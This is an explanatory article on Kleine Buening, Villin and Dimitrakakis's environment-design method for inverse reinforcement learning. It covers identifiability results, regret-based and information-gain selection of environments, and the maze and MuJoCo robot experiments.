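# Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning, by Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis

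## Why demonstrations in one environment do not reveal a person's goals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from how they act. A person demonstrates a task, and an algorithm searches for goals that would explain the demonstration, so nobody has to write the goals down. But what a person does in one setting is usually compatible with many different goals. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the computer scientists Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis, addresses this weakness by letting the algorithm choose the settings in which the person demonstrates. Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis presented a preliminary version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. The full paper, with Villin as joint first author, was an oral presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024.

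### A maze with three goals

The running example in both versions is a maze on a grid, with three goal squares and some lava. Each square is a *state*. In each state the person demonstrating, whom the literature calls the *expert*, can take one of a few *actions*, here a step up, down, left or right. The *transition function* T gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Obstacles enter the problem at this point, because they change where a step leads. A *reward function* R assigns each state a number for how good it is: 1 for a goal, −1 for lava, 0 for the rest. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is worth

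R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected value of this sum. The states, actions, transition function, reward function R and discount factor together form a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm receives the reward function and searches for a good policy. In IRL, the learner knows all of these except R, which it must infer from recorded runs of the expert, called *trajectories*. From here on, "environment" means only the transition function, which is the layout of the maze without the rewards.

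Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, a run ends at the first goal the expert reaches, and safe paths of 4, 8 and 10 steps lead from the start to the three goals. If each goal has a reward of 1, their discounted values at the start are about 0.66, 0.43 and 0.35, so the expert walks to the nearest goal in every demonstration. A learner can tell from this that the nearest goal is attractive. If it sets that goal's reward at 1, it can infer only that the reward of the goal eight steps away is below roughly 1.5, since a higher reward would have made the longer walk worthwhile. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for that goal all fit the demonstrations. The learner also can't tell whether the lava is deadly, because the expert would stay away from a distant strip even if it were harmless and merely out of the way.

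The mistake does no harm while the maze stays the same. But if a wall blocks the nearest goal, an agent that has learned "that square is good, everything else is neutral" has no reason to visit the other two goals or avoid the lava. Putting up the same wall during the demonstrations would have prevented the error, because the expert would have walked to the second goal and the learner would have found out that it is one.

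More recordings from the original maze would not have helped, and neither would other kinds of feedback there, such as having people compare two trajectories, correct one, or hit an emergency stop. Larian, Lin and colleagues showed in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) that even unlimited feedback leaves some ambiguity about the reward if all of it comes from a single environment.

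### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity about rewards from ambiguity that matters. The harmless kind, *representational unidentifiability*, arises because different reward functions can describe the same preferences. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1; only the units and the zero point differ, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius. No observation could distinguish the two, and there is no need to. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1 and count two functions as the same if they then coincide. They also include constant rewards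 in this category, because someone indifferent between all states may behave in any way, so no behaviour can rule indifference out.

The problem in the maze is *experimental unidentifiability*, which means that two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one observed. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a grid in which an agent takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, somewhat less and pass through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding. A third layout shows how rewarding, because the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

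The algebra behind this is simple. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had shown in 2000 that a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state when the expert follows the policy. The condition means that replacing the policy's choice with action a for one step never leads to a higher expected value at the next state. Each such inequality is linear in R, so the rewards consistent with one environment form a region with flat sides. Once the learner knows the whole policy in that environment, more behaviour from it adds no new inequalities. Behaviour in a second environment does add inequalities, which can shrink the region.

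Amin and Singh first consider a learner that may set any transition function it likes on a fixed set of d states. Their algorithm begins with a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in its current state forever and moving to the other state in the pair, which reveals the better of the two. One experiment settles d/2 pairs at once, so about log₂ d experiments find the best state, and as many again find the worst. Every remaining state then offers a choice between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The agent's choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below the average value of the gamble. Adjusting α halves the uncertainty each time, for all states in parallel. Identifying every state's reward to within ε takes O(log(d/ε)) experiments in total, or about twenty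 for a hundred states and a precision of one hundredth.

This result shows that experimental unidentifiability can, in principle, disappear entirely, but it does not provide a practical method. Nobody can build a maze in which a step to the left lands a person in the far corner with probability 0.37, and Amin and Singh themselves call such control over the environment unrealistic. The argument also assumes that the agent never errs and that the learner sees the agent's full policy.

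Their second algorithm works with a restricted set of environments. It measures uncertainty by the volume of the region of reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour. Each round, it picks the environment that would reduce that volume most if the agent's behaviour were as uninformative as possible. This greedy rule has a performance guarantee, which greedy rules in general lack, because each environment's contribution only shrinks as others are added (a property called submodularity). If the best possible strategy guarantees a certain reduction in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of it in at most n·ln(V/ε), where V is an upper bound on the initial volume. Computing the volumes exactly is impractical, so the implementation estimates them each round from a sample of ten candidate environments and a thousand consistent reward functions.

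Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on 10×10 mazes in which the learner could place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest gap between estimated and true reward on any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| Choice of mazes | Error |
|---|---|
| Best result from any single maze | above 5 |
| Best non-adaptive (random) choice, 25 rounds | 0.97 |
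| Greedy choice, 16 rounds | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice, 25 rounds | 0.27 |

An error above 5 can mean misjudging the best square by half its value. An error of 0.97 is small enough to find that square, but a reward of 1 may still be estimated as nearly zero. The five minor squares stand out reliably only at an error of 0.27. Most of the improvement therefore came from using many mazes, even random ones. Choosing the mazes well made the smaller rewards visible and saved about a third of the rounds. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, probably because typical random mazes had little new information to add by then. These numbers come from the easier setting, in which the learner sees what the agent would do from every square.

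*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extends the 2016 paper, which was released only as a preprint, to a setting closer to that of an assistant working for one person over many tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, and the person adds a hidden reward that is the same for every task, such as consideration for other road users. A learner that can choose the tasks can identify the hidden reward to within ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, by raising and lowering the known reward until the person's choice changes. Because the scale of the known reward is given, the learner can also identify the scale of the hidden reward, leaving only an added constant undetermined. If the learner cannot choose the tasks, it may never identify the hidden reward, for instance because the same task keeps recurring. For that case,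 the paper gives an algorithm that makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes, where a mistake is a task on which the learner's policy loses more than ε and the person has to provide a demonstration.

### When two environments are enough

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reached a more optimistic count by assuming an expert who chooses at random among all actions but favours the better ones. This expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets how random the choice is. Such an expert reveals far more than one who always chooses the best action, because the frequency of each choice shows how much better some actions are than others.

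Even so, one environment does not suffice. Cao and colleagues proved that for any function v on the states, the reward

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

with the sum running over next states s′, produces exactly the observed policy π. (Their rewards may depend on the action as well as the state.) A count of unknowns shows why. A maze with 100 squares and 4 actions has 400 rewards to find, but since the action probabilities in each square add up to one, the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 free, one for each square. The function v is the expert's valuation of the future, and in a single environment the learner cannot disentangle it from the immediate reward: the expert may be heading for a square because it is good in itself or because of where it leads.

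A second environment keeps the same reward but changes where actions lead from each square. Cao and colleagues showed that if the two transition functions differ enough, the reward can be recovered up to an added constant. Demonstrations from two experts with different discount factors can serve the same purpose. Cao and colleagues' condition was hard to check, and *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a calculation. The test stacks the matrices I − γT for every action in both environments into one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The reward can be identified up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states. Fairly similar environments can meet this condition. On a grid of 100 squares, it was enough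 for the agent to slip to a random neighbouring square 20% of the time in one version and 40% in the other.

Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of environments is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather or a stock price, changes regardless of what the expert does. They then asked when every reward consistent with the observed environments leads to optimal behaviour in a new one, which is a weaker requirement. This happens exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with changing wind, the reward remained unidentified, but after observing experts in four environments with different wind patterns, the learner could compute the right policy for other winds. The weaker requirement is more useful for anyone who wants a machine to act well, because it allows uncertainty about the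 reward that would not affect behaviour.

Both papers assume that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities in every state. A handful of recorded runs does not provide these probabilities, and statistical error matters because a small error in the transition probabilities can change the rank. The theorems also do not help to decide which environments to use when each demonstration takes up a person's time.

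### The loop of the 2024 paper

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from that shortage. The learner has a set of possible environments, which might be all the mazes obtainable by adding obstacles to a base layout, and a budget of m rounds. In each round it

1. chooses an environment from the set,
2. observes the expert act there,
3. updates its estimate of the reward function from all the demonstrations so far.

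The estimate then guides the next choice of environment, and the process stops after round m. The expert has the same reward function throughout. The learner sees only the expert's trajectories, so it learns nothing directly about squares the expert does not visit.

This is broadly Amin and Singh's adaptive experiment, including the mazes with movable walls. The 2024 paper cites the 2017 follow-up but not the 2016 paper. Its new rule selects the environment in which the learner's remaining uncertainty would lose it the most reward, whereas the greedy rule of 2016 shrinks the volume of consistent rewards and so spends effort on any difference between them. The 2024 paper also extends the loop to continuous control, such as simulated robots, where nobody can list the states or write down the inequalities above.

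The greedy volume rule of 2016 has theoretical guarantees, which the 2024 regret rule lacks. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which shares two authors with the 2024 paper, that the earlier work supports its choice of environments only by experiment. Those experiments compare the regret rule with fixed and random environments but not with the volume rule, so it is unknown which of the two rules makes better use of a small budget.

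## Choosing the next environment by expected regret, and the maze tests

To choose environments by regret, the learner needs a measure of how badly its current knowledge would serve it in each one. Suppose first that the reward function R is known. An agent that follows policy π in environment T has a loss of

V*(R,T) − V^π(R,T),

where V^π(R,T) is the discounted reward the policy can expect from the start, and V*(R,T) is what the best policy for R would earn in the same environment. The loss is zero if π is optimal and positive otherwise. In reality, the learner has only a belief P, which gives each candidate reward function a probability in light of the demonstrations so far. The average loss under this belief is the policy's *Bayesian regret*:

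BR(T,π) = Σ P(R) [V*(R,T) − V^π(R,T)],

with the sum running over the candidates R. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis select the environment that attains

max_T min_π BR(T,π).

The inner minimum is the regret of the best policy the learner could follow in T, given what it believes. The outer maximum picks the environment where this regret is largest, called the *maximin environment*, and the expert demonstrates there next.

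### Why high regret makes a demonstration informative

Searching all policies for the one with the least regret sounds expensive, but a shortcut exists because value is linear in the reward. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward times the expected discounted number of visits to it. The visits depend on the policy and the environment but not on R. The policy's average value over the belief therefore equals its value under the average reward function, R̄. Since V*(R,T) does not depend on π either, the policy with the least regret is the optimal policy for R̄, and Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis could write the inner minimum as

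Σ P(R) V*(R,T) − V*(R̄,T).

In decision theory, this quantity is called the expected value of perfect information. It is how much more reward an agent about to act in T can expect if it first learns the true reward function.

The slides for the ICML talk by Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis work through a case with two candidates, R₁ with probability 0.3 and R₂ with probability 0.7, and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first maze, a single policy is optimal under both. It earns 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 whichever candidate is true, so its regret is 0. In the second maze, the candidates call for different routes. The best policy for the average reward follows the likelier candidate, R₂, and again earns 0.9⁶ if that one is true. If R₁ is true it earns nothing, while an agent who knew this would have earned 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. The regret is

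0.3 × (0.9¹² − 0) + 0.7 × (0.9⁶ − 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.085,

so the learner chooses the second maze. (The slide gives 0.06, an arithmetic slip that does not affect the choice.) There, the expert's route will show which candidate is right.

The same holds more generally. If the regret in an environment is positive, no policy is optimal under every candidate, because such a policy would have no loss under any of them. So if the expert acts optimally and the learner sees the whole policy, that policy will be suboptimal under at least one candidate, which the learner can rule out. The learner can't tell from this argument how many candidates it will eliminate or how probable they were. In practice, the learner also sees less than the whole policy, and a single recorded run in an environment with chance events may never reach the state where the candidates disagree.

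Lemma 4.1 of the 2024 paper shows that if the maximin regret is zero, the average reward function R̄ leads to an optimal policy in every environment in the set. Regret is an average of losses that cannot be negative, so it is zero only if the policy for R̄ has no loss under any candidate reward function that still has positive probability. The learner may still be unsure about the reward, but only in ways that would not change what it should do.

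The lemma covers only environments in the set. If the set consists of mazes with different walls, zero regret implies nothing about a maze with a slippery floor. The lemma also helps only if the belief includes the true reward function. A learner whose belief rules out deadly squares could reach zero regret and still walk into lava.

### ED-BIRL

ED-BIRL combines the regret rule with Bayesian IRL, which starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it using the demonstrations. The update requires a model of how the expert acts. ED-BIRL uses the common *Boltzmann-rational* model, which resembles the noisy expert of Cao and colleagues. The probability π(a|s) of action a in state s is proportional to exp(c Q*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher c means a more reliable expert. At a fork where one path is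 worth 0.43 and the other 0.35, an expert with c = 10 takes the better path roughly twice as often as the other, and an expert with c = 50 takes it more than fifty times as often. The learner can also estimate c from the demonstrations, but this does not address people who do not behave like this at all.

Demonstrations from several environments fit into this scheme easily. Once the reward function and the environment are given, one demonstration has no bearing on the next, so their probabilities multiply:

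P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π π(a|s; R,Tᵢ),

where the product runs over every state and action in every recorded run, and Tᵢ is the environment of that run. A reward function must therefore explain all the demonstrations at once. One that values only the nearest goal explains the first maze well. After a wall has closed off that goal and the expert has walked straight to another, the same function makes the second walk look like an unlikely accident, and its probability drops.

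This distribution is too hard to compute exactly for more than a few candidate reward functions, so ED-BIRL samples from it. An algorithm such as Policy-Walk proposes small changes to a reward function and accepts or rejects each one so that it visits each region of the space of reward functions in proportion to its probability. The learner then calculates regret using the samples instead of the full distribution. Each proposed change requires recomputing the optimal values in every environment seen so far, which limits ED-BIRL to small problems.

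The Boltzmann model also weakens the results on regret. It gives every action some probability under any reward function, so a demonstration can make a candidate reward function very unlikely but never rule it out. If the prior includes candidates that require different policies, the true regret can approach zero without reaching it, and the condition of Lemma 4.1 never strictly holds. A weaker guarantee holds for a finite list of candidates. If the maximin regret is ε and the true reward function has probability p, the learner's policy loses at most ε/p in any environment in the set, because the true function alone contributes p times the policy's loss to the regret.

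The remaining step is to search the set of environments. With a short list, the learner can calculate the regret for each. But if it can choose among 15 sets of transition probabilities in each of 50 states, as in one of the tests below, there are more than 10⁵⁸ combinations. *Extended value iteration* handles such cases, provided that the choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly recalculates each state's value from those of the states that can follow it, until the numbers settle. The extended version keeps a separate table of values V_R for each sampled reward function and another for their average. In each state s, it selects the transitions that maximize

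E_R[max_a Σ T(s′|s,a) V_R(s′)] − max_b Σ T(s′|s,b) V_R̄(s′),

where E_R is the average over the samples and the sums run over next states s′. It then updates all the tables accordingly. The first term is what agents who knew their reward function would expect from the next state on, and the second is what an agent guided by the average would expect. The result is only an approximation to the maximin environment, since the choice that widens this gap in one state need not widen it at the start, where the learner measures regret.

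### Regret or information?

A learner could instead choose the environment whose demonstration should reveal the most about the reward function, regardless of the effect on performance. *Expected information gain* measures this in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is correct. Amin and Singh's volume rule is based on a similar idea.

Expected regret and information gain can select different mazes. Suppose that in one maze the direct route crosses a square that has a 1% probability of being deadly. Crossing has a regret of 100 if the square is deadly, and taking a detour has a regret of 2 if it is safe. The learner's best policy is to cross, with an expected regret of 0.01 × 100 = 1. The expert's route will show whether the square is deadly, but the learner was already almost certain that it is safe, so the demonstration provides only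 0.08 bits. In a second maze, two goals are equally likely to be the better one, and picking the wrong one has a regret of 1. The expected regret is 0.5, and the demonstration provides one bit. Expected regret therefore selects the first maze, which is the better choice for an agent that will have to use the direct route. Information gain selects the second, which is the better choice for a scientist studying the expert's motives.

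Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis give two practical reasons for using regret. First, learning about states that no optimal policy visits in any environment wastes a demonstration. Second, the regret rule tends to choose environments the expert can solve, because regret is close to zero where the agent's actions make little difference.

However, the regret rule measures what the learner would gain from knowing everything about the reward, and doesn't predict how much a demonstration would reveal. A maze may have high regret because any of fifty squares could be a goal, even though the expert will walk to only one of them. Information gain accounts for the expert's likely behaviour.

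It matters how a rule does this. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise a heuristic that Kweon, Hwang and Park had proposed in 2023 (not the regret rule, which they mention only as related work). The heuristic requests demonstrations from starting points where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tried it on a 6×6 grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions in jail are equally pointless, so the expert chooses among them at random, and the heuristic asked for demonstrations from jail every time and learned nothing useful. Expected information gain avoids the trap because it is the average of

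log p(τ|R,T) − log p(τ|T)

over the candidates R and the trajectories τ that each would produce. It measures how much better the learner could predict the demonstration if it knew the reward function. In jail that knowledge would not help, so the gain is zero. On this grid and on a 7×7 grid with random rewards, information gain left less uncertainty about the reward than random choice or the heuristic, and it led to better policies. The formula also applies to a choice of transition functions, but the experiments varied only the starting square.

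*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a second paper by the same group (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), combines the two criteria by seeking information about the regret. In each state, the current policy may be right, nearly right or wrong by more than a set amount relative to each alternative action, and the learner requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about which of these is true. On a 10×10 grid with two possible starting squares, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero regret within 50 queries, while a rule seeking information about the reward did worse. On an 8×8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two rules did about equally well. This supports using regret, because a learner can act well without knowing the full reward when much of the environment doesn't matter.

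Unlike the maximin rule, this method has a bound on the expected number of queries before the learner's policy is probably close to optimal. The bound is far too loose for planning. For 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a fairly reliable expert (c = 4) and a 90% probability that the policy loses at most 0.1, it exceeds a trillion queries.

Two other projects use information theory to choose environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) proposes environments to an engineer who writes and revises a reward function by hand, choosing those expected to reveal the most about what the engineer wants. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) generates environments for IRL that maximize the entropy of the expert's behaviour, and reports that this improves reward learning. This entropy equals the information gain if neither the expert nor the environment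 behaves randomly. If the expert is noisy, it also includes the noise, which was the flaw in the jail example.

Villin and colleagues have since compared information gain with the regret rule. They generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions, let each method collect 100 demonstrations, and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. In an "even" set, rewards learned in one environment transferred about equally poorly to all the others. In an "uneven" set, some environments had much more in common than others. The table gives the worst loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100.

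| Choice of environments | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Regret rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

As in Amin and Singh's mazes, most of the benefit in the even set came from using several environments at all, and the regret rule did slightly worse there than using the environments in turn. In the uneven set it clearly beat using them in turn but lost to information gain. Villin and colleagues paired both rules with the same non-Bayesian method of estimating rewards, so these results apply to the selection rule, not to ED-BIRL as a whole. Information gain also required less computation, because it reuses policies that the reward estimation has already produced.

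### Tests on mazes and random environments

The main test of ED-BIRL in the 2024 paper used the maze with three goals and lava. The learner could add, move or remove obstacles, but could not change the goals or the lava. It had three rounds and saw two runs by a simulated expert in each maze. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis compared ED-BIRL with three rounds in one fixed maze and with three random mazes, in which each square had a 30% chance of becoming an obstacle. All three methods used the same Bayesian inference.

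ED-BIRL located all three goals and nearly all the lava. Three mazes are the fewest that could have revealed three goals, since the expert walks only to the nearest goal it can reach. The regret rule explains this efficiency, because once the learner knows one goal, it has a good policy wherever that goal is easy to reach, and regret is low there. Regret is high in a maze that blocks the known goal and leaves open many squares that might be goals, where the expert has to show the learner something new.

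The fixed maze revealed only the goal in the top right corner, and the random mazes did not reveal all three goals either. On a second layout, ED-BIRL again found every goal and some of the lava, while the other methods found one goal each. Random mazes did not reveal all three goals even after more rounds, because the top right goal was still the nearest in each maze.

The evidence consists of pictures of a few runs, with no count of how often each method succeeds. The random mazes vary from run to run, and the paper presents the ones it shows only as examples. Some were impossible to solve because obstacles cut the expert off from every goal. A program can detect and replace such mazes in advance, which would have made random choice a stronger competitor.

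Unsolvable mazes may still be informative, although the 2024 paper describes them as yielding no information at all. The information-gain rule of Villin and colleagues often selected them. If the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, a noisy expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is much better or worse than the others. On 7×7 mazes, learning was also faster with their rule than with the regret rule, whether there were 5, 20 or 100 to choose from.

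The second test of ED-BIRL measured whether the learned rewards transfer. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis generated a random base environment with 50 states and four actions. In each state, the learner could choose among 15 variants of the transition probabilities, each moving at most a quarter of the probability to different next states. It saw one run per round for ten rounds. The researchers then computed the best policy for the learned reward in each of 500 test environments and scored it by the true reward. Of the test environments, only the base environment had been available for demonstrations.

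On average over five randomly generated problems, ED-BIRL had a lower loss than random choice and the fixed environment throughout the ten rounds. Five problems is a small sample, but the comparison is fairer than the one in the mazes, where obstacles could make a random environment useless. All three methods did worse as the test environments differed more from the base environment. ED-BIRL was slightly ahead even in the base environment, where the fixed method had collected all its demonstrations.

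## The approximate version for continuous control and its results

ED-BIRL works only for small problems, such as grid mazes. A simulated robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, and the learner can run a physics simulator but has no table of transition probabilities. For such tasks, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced Bayesian IRL with *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which represents the reward function as a neural network.

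### Learning a reward by telling two agents apart

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up AIRL as a contest between a policy and a classifier. The policy acts in the environment. The classifier receives single steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and estimates the probability that a step comes from the expert's recordings and not from the policy. The two take turns: the classifier trains on the latest runs, and then the policy trains to take steps that the classifier attributes to the expert. The classifier has the form

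D(s,a,s′) = exp(f(s,a,s′)) / [exp(f(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is a learned function. The policy's reward for a step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a,s′) − log π(a|s). So f serves as the reward, and the second term encourages the policy to keep some randomness. If the policy ends up acting exactly like the expert, the classifier can only guess. D is then 1/2 everywhere, and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

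An older method, *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), also trains a policy against a classifier, but without this formula. Its classifier also ends up at 1/2 everywhere, and Fu and colleagues point out that this leaves no usable reward to extract, because π does not appear separately in the classifier. Stopping training earlier does not help much, because the classifier compares how often the expert and the policy visit each state and take each action there, and those frequencies depend on the environment. A reward derived from them therefore fails when the environment changes, according to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

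An unrestricted f has a similar problem. The expert's action probabilities reflect how good each action is in one particular environment. If the gap in a wall is on the left, f rewards stepping left, and it will go on doing so after the gap has moved to the right. AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward function the learner aims to recover, and h is a *shaping term*. The h terms cancel along a run because each state's h is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. Only the value at the start remains, so h cannot change which policy is best. It plays the same role as the function v in the result by Cao and colleagues, which is the expert's valuation of the future. AIRL uses a separate network for this valuation so that g can describe what is good about the state itself.

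This works only if g depends on the state alone. If g could also depend on the action, it could account for the whole preference for stepping left, and the split would achieve nothing. Fu and colleagues proved that when the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the expert in one environment leads to the right policy in all others, given a technical condition on how the states connect. They also proved that a reward must be state-only to be right in every environment.

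The first result seems to make environment design unnecessary, but only if the learner knows the expert's action probabilities everywhere, as the proof assumes. Fifty recordings of the same route don't show how the expert would act on the squares it avoids. The result is consistent with Cao and colleagues because it excludes most of the rewards they allow. In their maze with 100 squares and 4 actions, a state-only reward has 100 unknowns, and the expert's policy supplies 300 numbers.

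In their own tests, Fu and colleagues trained AIRL on a four-legged "ant" robot, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With a new policy trained on the learned reward, the ant turned around to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. This policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL had learned on the intact ant. But the state-only restriction lowered AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892 when it imitated an expert on an unchanged running robot.

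### From one environment to several

AIRL-ME, the extension in the 2024 paper, holds one such contest in each environment where the expert has given demonstrations. Environment Tᵢ has its own policy πᵢ, and its own classifier

Dᵢ(s,a,s′) = exp(fᵢ(s,s′)) / [exp(fᵢ(s,s′)) + πᵢ(a|s)], with fᵢ(s,s′) = g(s) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s).

The reward g is the same in all of them, while each environment has a separate shaping term hᵢ. Training repeats four steps:

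1. Each policy collects runs in its own environment.
2. Each classifier learns to distinguish these runs from the expert's runs in that environment. All classifiers adjust the shared g, and each adjusts its own hᵢ.
3. The rewards log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ) are recalculated.
4. Each policy improves a little on its new reward.

At the end, AIRL-ME keeps only g. Each environment needs its own shaping term h because a state's value depends on the environment. For example, a square next to a goal is much less valuable if a wall separates them. If all environments shared one h, g would have to account for these differences in value.

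Another, more direct reason to leave actions out of the reward is that the same action has different effects in different environments. A motor command swings a heavy leg less far than a light one, so a reward for the command itself could not be right for both.

### Choosing environments without a posterior

AIRL produces a single reward function, whereas the regret rule needs a belief over many. ED-AIRL builds a substitute. After each round, it runs ordinary AIRL on the newest environment's demonstrations alone, which adds one estimate to a growing list R₁, R₂, …, R_k. It treats all estimates on the list as equally likely. It also runs AIRL-ME on all the demonstrations so far to obtain a joint estimate, its best guess. To score a candidate environment T, it trains a policy π there on the joint estimate and calculates

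(1/k) Σ [V*(Rᵢ,T) − V^π(Rᵢ,T)],

where the sum runs over the k separate estimates. Finding V*(Rᵢ,T) means training another policy in the simulator for each Rᵢ. The expert demonstrates next in the environment with the highest score. Since AIRL leaves the scale of a reward open, ED-AIRL first rescales each estimate by its minimum and maximum.

Unlike a Bayesian belief, which in ED-BIRL can make an early candidate improbable after later demonstrations, the list in ED-AIRL keeps the estimate from the first environment at full weight whatever the expert does later. The joint estimate is also not the average of the list, so the policy it produces may not be the one with the least regret. The score is better understood as a measure of disagreement between what each environment suggests alone and what they suggest together. After the first round it does not measure even this, because both estimates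 come from the same demonstrations and differ only through the randomness of training. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis use the absolute difference in value at this point, which at least screens out environments where the agent's actions make no difference.

The method needs O(|subset| × m²) policy optimizations, where m is the number of environments chosen and the subset is a random sample of candidates scored each round. With five rounds and five candidates per round, as in the robot tasks, scoring alone requires training 70 policies. With ten of each, as in the maze below, it requires 540. A robot run took half a day to a full day on one machine. Villin and colleagues cite this amount of computation as a reason to replace the rule.

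### Several environments or well-chosen ones?

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis ran the tests in a continuous maze and on three robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the snake-like Swimmer. For each task, they created 20 demo environments, where the learner could observe the expert, and 10 separate test environments. The mazes differed in their walls, and the robot environments differed in gravity and in features of the robot's body. The experts were policies trained on the true reward.

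Every method received 50 expert trajectories. AIRL observed all of them in the unmodified base environment. ED-AIRL and its control, DR-AIRL, started with the base environment and then added others, up to five in total for the robots and ten in the maze. DR-AIRL picked the added environments at random (domain randomization). Both methods learned the reward with AIRL-ME, so they differ only in how they choose environments. To score a learned reward, the researchers trained a new policy on it in each test environment and measured how well that policy did by the true reward. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. The table shows average test scores with standard errors, over five runs in the maze and ten in the other tasks.

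| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| DR-AIRL | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| AIRL | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |

The average scores over the four tasks are about 37 for AIRL, 51 for DR-AIRL and 57 for ED-AIRL. Randomly varying the environments accounts for roughly 14 of the 20 points that ED-AIRL gains over AIRL, and designing them accounts for the other 6. DR-AIRL and ED-AIRL both score above AIRL in every task, although DR-AIRL leads by only one point in the maze. The gains are clearest in Hopper, where each method's lead over AIRL is more than three times the combined standard error of the two scores.

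Among these four tasks, ED-AIRL beats DR-AIRL only in the maze and on Swimmer, by about 1.5 and 1.2 combined standard errors, and differences of that size easily arise by chance. DR-AIRL, which chooses environments at random, does slightly better on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The evidence for designing environments is somewhat stronger in the demo environments, where ED-AIRL leads by 68 to 52 in the maze and by 80 to 45 on Swimmer, nearly two standard errors each. But the learner could have observed the expert in these environments, so they are a weaker test of transfer.

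The experiment's design may also have hidden part of the benefit. In the maze, both methods used half of the demo environments, which left little room for a better selection. On the other hand, one of the 20 mazes was deliberately uninformative, because the agent could not move in it. ED-AIRL consistently avoided this maze, as a person choosing by hand would have. It also avoided another uninformative maze and those that resembled the base maze. DR-AIRL had a 47% chance of including any given maze other than the base one, so on average it used about five of its 50 trajectories on the two uninformative mazes.

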